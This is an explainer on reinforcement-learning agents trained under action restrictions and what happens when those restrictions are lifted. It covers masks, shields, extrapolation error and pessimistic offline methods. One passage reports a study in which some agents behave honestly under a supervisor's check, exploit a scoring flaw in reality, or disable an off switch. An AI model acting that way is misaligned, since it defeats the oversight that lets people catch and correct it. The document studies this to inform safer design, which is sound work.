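# What happens when an agent trained under action restrictions is given wider permissions

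## Restricted training and the question of wider permissions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Developers often bar the agent from some actions while it learns, usually because a mistake would cost money or hurt someone. A restriction is a rule outside the agent that stops it from carrying out certain actions. A blocked action is one that the restriction prevented throughout training, so nobody observed what followed from it. The developer or a customer may later want to loosen the restriction. Such a widening allows some or all of the blocked actions after training, which is difficult because the agent has no experience of the newly allowed actions.

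Suppose a company lets an office agent read incoming mail and write drafts, but not send or delete anything. An employee grades each draft and handles all outgoing mail, and the agent's record ends with the grade. After six months of good grades, the company considers letting the agent send mail.

Real products have taken this step. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reported in August 2026 that Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, could now write and send Gmail messages without asking for permission. Users can still make it wait for their approval, as Vătu (2026), in *How to let Claude send emails for you*, explains. (A new permission for users need not involve a blocked action in the strict sense, since a model may have practised sending during training.)

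### Situation, action and reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop in which, at each step, the agent observes a situation s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. For the office agent, the situation is the state of the mailbox, the action is to read, draft, send or delete, and the reward is the employee's grade, such as one point for a draft that needs no changes. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems, a neural network usually computes the policy.

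Many useful actions earn nothing at once. Reading the earlier messages in a thread brings no points, but it may lead to a better draft. The agent therefore needs a prediction of the total future reward from an action, and this is its value estimate, or Q-value. The quantity that it tries to predict is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \mid s, a \,\right]$$

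where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the symbol E stands for the average over everything that might happen if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy π. With γ at 0.9, reading a thread (0 points) and then writing a draft that earns 1 point gives a total of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The formula defines the true value. The agent has only an estimate, which it fits to experience, and a network with an output for "send" will produce a number there whether or not any experience stands behind it. (The error in such a number is extrapolation error.)

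Experience is stored as logged data, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* as a set of entries, one per step, each containing the situation, the action, the next situation and the reward. The policy that chose the logged actions is called the logging policy. The office agent's log may have hundreds of thousands of entries for reading and drafting, but it has none for sending.

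### Forms of restriction

Developers can block an action in several ways. An agent can learn that it hit a limit from penalties and visible refusals, but not from masks, missing tools or silent overrides.

A mask removes blocked actions from the agent's options before it chooses. Huang and Ontañón (2020) describe the usual method in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. The policy network gives every action a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Before that conversion, the mask replaces the score of each blocked action with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000. If the office agent scored its four actions equally, each would have a probability of 0.25 without the mask. With the mask, reading and drafting would each have a probability of 0.5, and the other two would have almost 0. Training then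 adjusts the scores based on the reward, but Huang and Ontañón show that the adjustment is zero for masked actions. The agent never tries to send, so it is never refused, and no reward directly changes its score for sending.

A shield is a restriction that developers compute from a safety specification, a precise statement of what must never happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. A shield placed before the agent supplies a list of safe actions and works much like a mask. A shield placed after the agent checks the chosen action and substitutes a safe one if the choice would break the specification. The agent needs no information that a shield exists.

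What an agent learns from such an override depends on how the developer records it in the training data. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) describe three options in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the office agent chooses "send", the override saves the message as a draft instead, and the employee awards a point. The developer can record a draft that earned a point, which is accurate but gives the agent no information about sending. The developer can instead record "send" with a point, which credits sending with the draft's reward. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this second option, reasoning that the shield will keep replacing unsafe choices with safe ones. If the shield is removed, however, the agent still values sending, even though sending never earned the reward. The third option is to record "send" with a deduction, and only this one teaches the agent to avoid sending.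 The effect of overrides also depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some common algorithms learn as though overrides did not exist, while others learn to avoid overrides that reduce their reward.

The environment can also discard the forbidden attempt and deduct from the reward without substituting another action. Huang and Ontañón tried this in a small strategy game where the agent gathers resources, with penalties from 0 to 1 per invalid attempt. On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40, the same as agents with a mask. Agents with a penalty of 1 stopped making invalid attempts but scored 0, so the heavy penalty seems to have suppressed useful behaviour too. Penalties have another drawback if the agent's permissions will later be widened. The office agent would learn that trying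 to send messages reduces its reward, which reflects the old rule, and would learn nothing about what happens when a message goes out.

The last form of restriction is absence, where the agent has no tool for the action or no network connection to carry it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates several levels at which a developer can withhold permission, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step may call a given tool, and which recipient or amount the call may contain. The level affects what the agent can learn. An office agent with no "send" tool has no call to attempt, whereas one that can see the tool and gets an error when it calls it can learn where the boundary lies. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues for absence on security grounds, because nobody can misuse a credential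 that does not exist in the system, however capable the agent is. That is true of the credential itself, but the agent may still be able to reach the same result by another route.

### Why more data does not help

The support of a policy is the set of situation-action pairs to which it gives positive probability. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) define a logging policy as having "full support" for a second policy if, in every situation, it gives positive probability to every action the second policy might take there.

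A blocked action, unlike a rare one, lies outside the support because the restriction sets its probability to zero. Suppose the office agent drafts a reply in French to one message in a thousand. A log of 100,000 messages would contain about 100 French replies and a log of a million about 1,000, so collecting a longer log is enough to get more examples. Sending is blocked, so a log of any length would contain no examples of it.

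Some gaps are only partial. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a 100-litre water tank, the shield forbids opening the inflow valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The log still contains many openings at lower levels, which offer some guide to what an opening at 95 litres would do. In *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "new actions" for those the logging policy never takes in any situation, and treat them as the harder case. Sending is a new action in this sense. The company would have the easier problem if it had let the agent send to colleagues but not to customers.

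Two research fields deal with gaps of this kind. Offline reinforcement learning studies how to learn a policy from a fixed set of logged data, without trying anything new. Levine and colleagues say its core difficulty is answering "what if" questions, because the learner has to act differently from the logging policy to do better than it, and the log does not contain the results of acting differently. Off-policy evaluation is narrower. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) defines it as using data collected by one policy to estimate how well a different policy would perform. This is useful when a live trial would be costly or risky.

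Widening an agent's permissions raises both problems. The company has a log from an agent that could not send messages, and it wants to know how well an agent that can send them would perform (off-policy evaluation) and what such an agent should do (offline reinforcement learning). Unlike in the offline setting, the company can also let the agent send a few messages and look at the results.

The standard method of off-policy evaluation can badly misjudge a policy that takes actions missing from the log. It reweights the logged entries, so if the new policy would take a logged action twice as often as the logging policy did, that entry counts double. Actions with no entries contribute zero to the total. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which rewards run from −1 to 0. A good policy has a true average of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, and 60% of the bad policy's choices are actions that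 the logging policy never takes. If each of those actions earns −1, they account for −0.6 of the bad policy's average. The estimate omits that part, so both policies appear to earn −0.1, even with unlimited data from the same logging policy.

The direction of the error therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, not on what the untried actions would do. If rewards run from −1 to 0, a missing outcome counts as the best possible result, so the learner favors untried actions. If they run from 0 to 1, it counts as the worst, and the learner avoids those actions.

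### Three outcomes of a widening

Once the company grants the permission, the office agent may ignore it and keep drafting emails without ever sending one. Kishimoto and colleagues report that standard methods of learning from logs fail to choose new actions even when some would earn high rewards. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits (2026)* likewise holds that existing methods cannot evaluate or choose such actions. Ignoring the permission wastes an opportunity but does no immediate harm. It is weak evidence of safety, though, because nobody has yet seen the agent send anything, and an unusual mailbox or further training might change its behaviour.

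The agent may instead use the new actions badly. The office agent might send a good draft to the whole company because its grades had never depended on who received a reply. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem in games. Their agents trained with a mask that hid actions that were impossible at that moment, such as descending stairs where there were none. Performance collapsed without the mask because the agents had never needed to tell possible actions from impossible ones. When the researchers also trained the network to predict which actions were possible, and used those predictions in place of the mask, the agent scored 43.2, against 43.9 with the true mask. These agents could practise each action wherever it was possible, whereas the office agent has never sent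 a message.

The remaining possibility is that the agent uses the new actions well. Kishimoto and colleagues built a method that does this under some conditions, for tasks such as choosing a film's thumbnail image. It describes each thumbnail by its features (which characters appear, where the title sits, how large it is) and predicts the reward of an unseen combination from features that appear separately in the log. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the method picked good new actions and maintained overall performance. It is doubtful that this would help the office agent, because the most important feature of sending a message is that it leaves the office and cannot be recalled, and no action in the log has that feature.

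### Four views on loosening a restriction

People who face a widening can respond in four ways, each with a literature behind it.

- The agent should act only where there is data, so the policy gives every action outside the support a probability of zero, which is one of the remedies that Sachdeva and colleagues analyse.
- Existing records are enough to judge untried actions, provided that a model can extrapolate from recorded outcomes to the missing ones, as Kishimoto and colleagues attempt.
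- New permissions should come in stages, each with a small set of newly allowed actions and a test before the next, much like the methods in Krasowski and colleagues' survey that start from a cautious set of safe states and extend it with experience.
- The restriction should stay, because, as Alshiekh and colleagues argue for their shield, training does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

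## What training leaves behind for blocked actions

Which of these views is right depends partly on what an agent has stored for an action it never took. This varies with the learning method, and sometimes with details that a developer would not think of as safety decisions. Some agents take the blocked action as soon as the restriction is lifted and others never take it, although neither has learned anything about what it does.

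### A table of values

The simplest agents keep a table with one value estimate for each action in each situation. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, begins with an arbitrary number in every cell and changes one cell per step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The target, shown in the large brackets, is the reward the agent has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. With α at 0.1, an estimate of 0 and a target of −4 give a new estimate of −0.4, and repeating the update many times brings the estimate close to −4.

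The rule changes only the cell for the action the agent took. A situation-action pair missing from the data therefore keeps its starting value, as Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) note in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Programmers often set this value to 0 for convenience.

Suppose the office agent's grades are deductions for mistakes, and its two allowed actions have learned values of −4 and −6. Sending still has its starting value of 0, the highest of the three, so the agent sends a message at the first opportunity after its permissions are widened. If the grades are positive and the learned values are +4 and +6, the agent doesn't send messages.

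The company could turn one agent into the other by adding one point to its grade at every step. With γ at 0.9 and a task that never ends, this adds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to every learned value, so −4 and −6 become 6 and 4. The agent's preference between reading and drafting stays the same, and nobody would notice a difference during training, but sending drops from first place to last.

### A policy trained under a mask

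Many agents learn the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. Policy gradient methods raise the score of an action when a high reward follows it and lower the scores of the alternatives. Huang and Ontañón work through a case with four actions, each with a score of 1 and so a probability of 0.25. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the adjustment is +0.75 for the first action and −0.25 for each of the others. If a mask blocks the third action, the other three have a probability of 0.33 each, and the adjustments are +0.67 for the first action, −0.33 for the second and fourth, and 0 for the third.

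At every training step, the adjustments to the three allowed actions' scores add up to zero, apart from rounding. Each score in this example is a separate number, so the allowed scores still total 3 and average 1 after training. The blocked action's score is also 1, so it ends training with a higher score than every allowed action the agent has learned to rate below average.

Suppose training moves the three allowed scores to 4, −0.5 and −0.5, the blocked action's score stays at 1, and the developer then removes the mask. The softmax formula gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its score. These values are 54.6 for the good action, 0.61 for each bad action and 2.72 for the blocked one, or about 58.5 in total. The blocked action therefore has a probability of 2.72/58.5, or 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for each action the agent has learned is bad. Over 50 such choices, the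 agent has a chance of 1 − 0.9536⁵⁰, or about 91%, of using the blocked action at least once.

Longer training lowers this figure. If the allowed scores reach 7, −2 and −2, the blocked action's probability is 0.25%, and the chance of at least one use in 50 choices is about 12%. The blocked action is still 20 times as likely as either bad action. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action, instead of sampling from the probabilities, would not use the blocked action in either case. So the same trained network can behave quite differently under wider permissions, depending on how the developer has it select actions.

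Whether a blocked action's score gets zero adjustment also depends on how the programmer writes the mask. Huang and Ontañón tested a "naive" version in which the mask limits what the agent can do, but the adjustment uses the probabilities from before the mask. In the four-action example, the blocked action's score would then fall by 0.25 (times the step size) after the reward of 1. Because the agent never takes the blocked action, it can't earn a reward that would raise the score, which keeps falling as long as the other actions earn positive rewards. If they earn negative rewards, the blocked action's score rises. A programmer could easily miss this, because the naive version still solved the resource-gathering game on most maps, though on the largest map it needed 49% of the training period to do so, compared with 18% for the correct mask.

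Something similar can happen to actions that are allowed but rare. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that when language-model agents' training corpus contained few examples of switching, reinforcement learning made them switch even less.

### Shared parameters in neural networks

A neural network computes its estimates for different actions and situations using shared parameters. It first turns the situation, s, into a list of numbers called features, φ(s). It then multiplies these by a set of weights for each action, w_a, and adds up the results to get that action's score. Training under a correct mask does not adjust the weights for sending, but it does change the features, because the agent also uses them for reading and drafting.

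A network with two features might score sending using fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At the start, both features are 1 in every situation, so the score for sending is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. After training on drafts, the features might be 3 and −1 for a customer's complaint, and −1 and 3 for a colleague's question. The score for sending is then 1.4 for the complaint and 0.6 for the question. The agent has become more inclined to send in the first case and less inclined in the second, although it has not sent a message in either.

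Zabounidis and colleagues analysed one way in which shared parameters make an agent less likely to choose an action. It occurs without a mask, when the agent can attempt an action anywhere but the action works only in a few places. In the survival game Craftax, for instance, the agent can always try to descend, but nothing happens unless it is standing on a staircase. Each failed attempt lowers the weights for descending. Staircases share features with the corridors where the attempts failed, so the agent also becomes less likely to descend when on a staircase, before it has ever reached one.

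The researchers prove a limit on what is left of that probability. If the agent has not yet visited the situation s* after T training steps, and all n actions started out equally likely, then

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where K_T adds up the suppression from each step. A step contributes more when the agent attempts the action often, when the attempt is much worse than its average choice, and when the features of s* overlap more with those of the situations where the attempts took place. Each additional unit of K divides the limit by about 2.7. The theorem has two conditions: a failed attempt must always be worse than the best action that works, and the overlap of features must be positive.

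Craftax has 43 actions, so in the experiments the probability of descending began at 1/43, or 0.023. Within 50 million frames of the game it had fallen below 0.0001 on staircases, and it stayed under 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. It recovered only once the agent happened to reach staircases often enough to learn what descending was worth. Entropy regularisation, a common bonus for keeping the policy varied, keeps the probability above a minimum but does not stop it from falling.

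A restriction that silently discards attempts would probably have the same effect on the office agent. During training, the agent would call the "send" tool, waste a step and gradually stop calling it. After its permissions were widened, it would hardly ever send anything. A manager might take this for caution, but the agent would rarely use the tool only because sending used to achieve nothing.

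Masks prevent this suppression. In Zabounidis and colleagues' masked agents, the probability of descending on a staircase stayed between roughly 0.5 and 1. The drawback is in the features. The researchers compared the network's internal activity in situations where an action was possible with its activity where the action was impossible, and calculated the correlation, which would be 1 if the two were the same. In masked agents it stayed between about 0.8 and 1.0 throughout training. In the agents that also learned to predict which actions were possible, it dropped to about 0.4. (It fell to about 0.3 for descending in unmasked agents, but the researchers consider this a by-product of the collapse in the policy and not a sign that the agents had learned to recognise staircases.)

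Two situations could share most of their features and differ in the one that matters, so a high correlation alone does not prove that a network cannot tell them apart. These agents' collapse without the mask is stronger evidence. The theorem also assumes that features stay fixed, but in a real network they change, and the experiments covered only games with a set list of actions. Still, the reason for the high correlation would apply to the office agent. If it can never send a draft, its training does not reward it for distinguishing one that is ready to send from one that a manager should see first, unless the difference also affects the grade.

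Shared parameters can also push an estimate up. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* that a table leaves every untried action at its default value, but a neural network extrapolates from what it has observed. Fujimoto and colleagues give a small example with two situations, A and B, using an older method that estimates an action's value from the results of the same action in similar situations. The first action earns 1 point in A and leads to B. The second action earns nothing in B but leads back to A. The data contain only these two steps, which together are the best possible behaviour.

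With γ at 0.9, the method correctly values the first action in A at 5.26 and the second action in B at 4.74. Its only record of the first action comes from A, so it assigns 5.26 to that action in B as well. Because 5.26 is higher than 4.74, the agent in B keeps repeating the first action, which earns nothing there. The data are perfect and the estimates are correct for everything in them, but the agent fails once it can choose an action that the data don't show in that state.

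### How the error spreads, or waits

An error in the estimate for a blocked action may also distort the estimates for allowed ones, depending on whether the program takes the maximum in the Q-learning target over all actions or only the allowed ones.

Suppose drafting earns 1 point and leads to a situation where the allowed actions are worth 2 and 3, while the network's estimate for sending is 10. If the maximum covers only the allowed actions, the target for drafting is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. If it covers all actions, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the estimate for drafting would be far too high even if the log contained thousands of drafts. Reading, which earns nothing and comes one step earlier, would then get a target of 9 when it should get about 3.3.

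In a table, the damage is limited because the cell for sending stays at 10. In a network, raising the estimate for drafting may also raise the estimate for sending. Suppose the estimate for sending is always 1.2 times the estimate for drafting. When drafting is at 10, sending is at 12. The next target for drafting is then 11.8, which raises sending to about 14.2. The growth never stops, because each round multiplies the estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and then adds the reward. Gulcehre and colleagues describe this loop and prove that it can make training diverge to infinity.

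Tasks in which later rewards matter more are more exposed to extrapolation error. *Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) notes that the theoretical limit on this error grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit 100 times higher. Actual errors may be much smaller than this worst case.

Extrapolation errors can make estimates too high or too low, but they don't cancel out when the agent takes the maximum, because that selects the highest estimate. Suppose several untried actions are each worth 5, and each estimate is independently either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. With one action, the average estimate is 5, which is correct. With three actions, at least one estimate is too high in seven cases out of eight, so the maximum averages 6.5. With ten actions, it averages almost exactly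 7. Unblocking many actions at once therefore gives the agent more chances to find an overestimate.

An agent that can act freely corrects such overestimates by trying the action, getting a disappointing result and lowering the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that these errors can even help such an agent by leading it to explore. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) later found that the problem also affects agents that collect their own data, if the part of the network's input that depends on the action is large. The estimates jumped and performance dipped, but new experience reversed both changes. A restricted agent gets no such experience with the blocked action.

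If the program takes the maximum over allowed actions only, the error cannot spread to the other estimates. The values for reading and drafting are then sound, and training looks healthy. But the network still contains the wrong estimate for sending, which takes effect when the restriction is lifted and the agent compares all its actions for the first time. Gulcehre and colleagues trained agents without a maximum, so the agents learned only how well the logging policy's own actions turned out. The agents picked the action with the highest estimate only once they were in use. The researchers warn that even this single choice relies on extrapolation, and they added a training term that lowers the estimates for unseen actions.

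The safer way to train makes the problem harder to detect because it keeps the error from spreading. An error that spreads pushes the estimates for allowed actions well above the rewards the agent earns, and a developer can check for that. Without that spread, the developer would have to check the estimate for sending itself, and the log contains nothing to compare it with.

### Experiments with borrowed data

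Fujimoto and colleagues measured how much harm extrapolation error does in practice. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for hopping forward. Their agents learned with DDPG, a method in which one network estimates the values of actions and another picks the action with the highest estimate. One agent controlled the robot and collected data, and a second learned from those data without controlling the robot during training. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and tested the agents every 5,000 steps.

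They tried three kinds of data, each with 1 million steps:

- In the first experiment, the collecting agent added heavy random noise to its actions, so the data covered a wide variety of situations and actions.
- In the second, both agents learned at the same time from the same growing store of data.
- In the third, a fully trained expert collected the data.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In the shared-data experiment, the gap was large in every trial, even though both agents used the same method and the same data. With the expert data, the agent soon began to choose actions that the expert had never taken, because it had overestimated their value, and it failed to learn the task.

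Two further tests support missing actions as the cause. In the first, DDPG learned successfully from borrowed data on two much simpler tasks, where 5,000 steps of entirely random behaviour were enough to cover most of what an agent could do. In the second, the researchers used a method that keeps an agent close to the expert's actions and varied how far it could stray. As they loosened the limit, performance dropped and the estimates became less stable. This is close to a small widening of permissions, though the agent had no chance to learn from its new actions.

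Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined the shared-data case in more detail. An active agent learned by playing a video game, and a passive agent with the same design but different starting weights trained on the same data in the same order. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active one.

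The two networks tended to agree about the actions the active agent usually took and disagree about the rest. After 100 million steps, their preferred actions differed in more than 75% of situations on average. The passive agent strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the 57 games, so overestimation cannot be the whole explanation.

To test this, the researchers gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, which stopped its own errors from feeding back into its training. The overestimation disappeared, but the gap in performance shrank only a little. The passive agent also failed when its targets took no maximum over actions, and even when it only learned to predict the total rewards in the data. The researchers conclude that the problem occurs because a network extrapolates badly to actions that its data rarely contain, and that errors spreading through the targets make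 it worse. Masking the targets is therefore worthwhile for a developer, but it will not make the estimates for untried actions reliable.

In another version, the passive agent began as a copy of a trained active agent. The researchers stopped training the active agent but let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy started out playing well and its data came from the same policy it started with, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. More training on the same data made passive agents worse. The office agent could have a similar problem. Another six months of training on drafts would add no evidence about sending but might well change the agent's estimate for sending.

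The passive agent did better when the active agent took more random actions, which added variety to the actions in the data. Making the game itself more random varied the data without adding new actions, and it didn't help. Letting the passive agent collect some of its own data worked best. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of its training data came from its own play, and vanished at 50%.

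The active agents in these experiments occasionally took random actions, so every action appeared in the data. A blocked action never appears, and networks probably extrapolate to it no better than to actions they observed rarely. Such errors don't hurt performance in every task. The passive agent did fine at Pong, which Ostrovski and colleagues attribute to the game having only three actions, most of which do no lasting harm in most situations. An agent can likewise undo archiving a message, but not sending one.

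### Silent replacement and penalised attempts

The agents described so far mostly could not attempt the blocked action. Where a restriction overrides attempts instead, the learning method matters, and Langlois and Everitt compared four:

- Q-learning, as described above, values the next situation by its best action, as though the agent could always carry that action out.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the next action that the policy would choose, whether or not an override then replaces it.
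- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually takes place, after any override.
- Evolution strategies try out many complete policies and keep those that earn the most in total.

The researchers tested the methods on a task with a supervisor. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, then whether to complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3 respectively. When the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The researchers trained each method 100 times and got the same policy every time. In a second task, the agent could disable an off switch to keep a supervisor from interrupting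 it.

| Method | Behaviour in the supervised task | Typical reward | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw and is caught | −3 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Same as Q-learning | −3 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there | 1 | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves honestly in the check, then exploits the flaw in reality | 3 | Yes |

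Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore the supervisor. They earn the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be the best choice because their repeated attempts make the flaw in the scoring obvious. If someone removed the supervisor, these agents would exploit the flaw at once, but the record of aborted attempts would already have shown the risk. Evolution strategies give no such warning because their policy exploits the flaw without being blocked. A clean record under supervision is therefore poor evidence of how an agent would behave without it.

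These results do not carry over directly to an action that the restriction blocks every time. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the true values despite overrides, but the proof requires the agent to carry out every action in every situation infinitely often. In the supervised task, the exploit went through whenever the policy passed the check, so the agent had real results to learn from. An office agent whose messages never go out has no such results, so its estimate of the value of sending stays where it started or moves to wherever the network's extrapolation puts it.

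An override can leave such an agent choosing the same blocked action indefinitely. In the table where reading and drafting are worth −4 and −6, sending still has its starting value of 0, so the agent chooses "send". The override saves a draft instead, and the log accurately records a draft. Only the value for drafting changes, so the agent chooses "send" again the next time. A log of completed actions would show only drafts, so the company would learn more from a log of the actions the agent chose before each override.

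Penalizing attempts at a blocked action can leave the agent's estimate of that action's value too low. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for a refused attempt to send an email, the mailbox stays as it was, and the best allowed action is worth 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent learns a value of −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4 for sending. Sending might be worth 8 once it is permitted, but the agent does not find out because it prefers the action worth 6.

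Ostrovski and colleagues observe that agents correct overestimates by acting on them, but need deliberate exploration to correct underestimates. An office agent that overestimates the value of sending messages will discover its mistake after sending some bad ones, which harm the people who receive them. An agent that underestimates that value may never send a message, and so never collect the evidence that would change its estimate.

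## The view that agents should act only where there is data

An agent's estimate of the value of an action that nobody has tried is likely to be wrong, and researchers who favour pessimism would rather it be too low than too high. A pessimistic agent gives low estimates to actions it has little data on, so it avoids them. If the company trains its office agent this way and then lets it send messages, the agent will keep writing drafts instead of sending them.

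### The case for pessimism

The main argument is statistical and applies even without neural networks. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) considers a program that picks the action with the highest average reward in a log. The fewer times an action appears, the more its average depends on luck. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and appears 400 times, so its average is close to 0.5. Nine other actions are worth 0 and appear once each, and single rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the nine has a 31% chance of averaging above 0.5, so the program has about a 96% chance of choosing a worthless action, only because the log has so little data on it.

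Jin and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner avoids this mistake. They call its policy the "best effort" that the data allow, since no other method can do reliably better. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) make the same case in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Their algorithms are "not allowed to jump to conclusions without sufficient proof" and fall back on the old policy when they lack it.

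A blocked action is the extreme case because it has no average at all, only a starting value or a network's extrapolation.

### Choosing among familiar actions

Fujimoto and colleagues responded to the failures they had found with borrowed data by limiting the agent's choices. In a table, their method changes only the Q-learning target, which becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \,:\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

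where B is the log. The maximum covers only actions that the log contains for that situation, and the agent follows the same rule when it acts. The office agent whose untried 0 for sending beat its learned values of −4 and −6 would now read instead, because the log has no entry for sending and the 0 never enters the comparison. A mask has the same effect during training, but it is gone once the company removes it. This constraint comes from the log, so it outlasts the restriction.

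If each action always has the same result in a given situation and the log consists of complete sequences, the constrained agent provably does at least as well as the logging policy from any situation in the log. One record of each step is then enough for an exact estimate, but when results depend partly on chance, an exact estimate may require an unlimited number of records. Office work involves chance, since two customers can react differently to the same reply.

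A robot's movements vary continuously, so it rarely repeats an action exactly. The full method, BCQ, therefore trains an extra network to generate actions that resemble the logged ones. It generates n candidates, adjusts each by at most Φ, and picks the one with the highest value estimate. With one candidate and no adjustment, the agent imitates the logged behavior. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

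Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on their three kinds of borrowed data and on a fourth kind. The fourth was 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily the rest. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the logging policy every time, and on the noisy data it did far better than the expert's recorded behaviour. So an agent can stay close to its data and still improve on the behaviour recorded there, by picking out the better actions.

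The method depends on what counts as similar. Sending a message and saving it as a draft involve the same text and recipient. If those make up most of an action's description, a network could easily generate "send" because it is so similar to "draft".

### Lowering the estimates of undocumented actions

Conservative Q-learning keeps every action in the comparison but lowers the estimates that the log does not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the agent to minimise

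$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat{\pi}_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

The second half is the usual training error, the squared gap between estimate and target for the logged steps. The first half, which is new, takes a number close to the highest estimate of any action (the logarithm of the sum) for each situation in the log, and subtracts the average estimate of the logged actions, weighted by how often the logging policy took them. α sets the weight of this difference.

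Minimising the new term pushes each action's estimate down in proportion to its softmax probability and up in proportion to its share of the log. Suppose the estimates for drafting, reading and sending are 3, 2 and 10. Sending has a softmax probability of 99.9% and never appears in the log, so its estimate gets nearly all of the downward push and no upward push. By the time the estimate has fallen to −3, sending has a probability of 0.2% and the push is weak, but no logged result raises the estimate again. If the agent samples its actions with these probabilities, it still has about a 9% chance of sending at least one message in 50 choices.

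Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the agent does not overestimate the value of its own policy. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action appears in the log for every logged situation, which is false for a blocked action. In their formulas, the penalty on a new policy grows without limit as the logged share of an action it takes approaches zero. If the new policy takes an action half the time and the logging policy did too, the action adds nothing to the penalty. If the logging policy took it 1% of the time, it adds 24.5, and at 0.01% it adds about 2,500.

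The method has known weaknesses. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method performs worse as the share of random behaviour rises in a data set that mixes random and expert behaviour. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that it guards against unfamiliar actions but does nothing to guide the agent in unfamiliar situations. When they also trained the agent on slightly altered copies of the logged situations, favouring actions that lead back to the situations that follow in the log, its score on one Hopper data set rose from 48.6 to 101.2. The office agent could face this problem after sending a single message, if it gets an angry reply of a kind that its log does not contain.

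### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Jin and colleagues make the link between evidence and caution explicit. They estimate an action's value from the log and then subtract a penalty Γ. For a table of values, the penalty is

$$\Gamma(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a) + 1}}$$

where N(s,a) is the number of times the log contains the action in that situation and β is a constant for the whole problem. With 400 records the penalty is 0.05β, with 12 it is 0.28β, and with none it is β.

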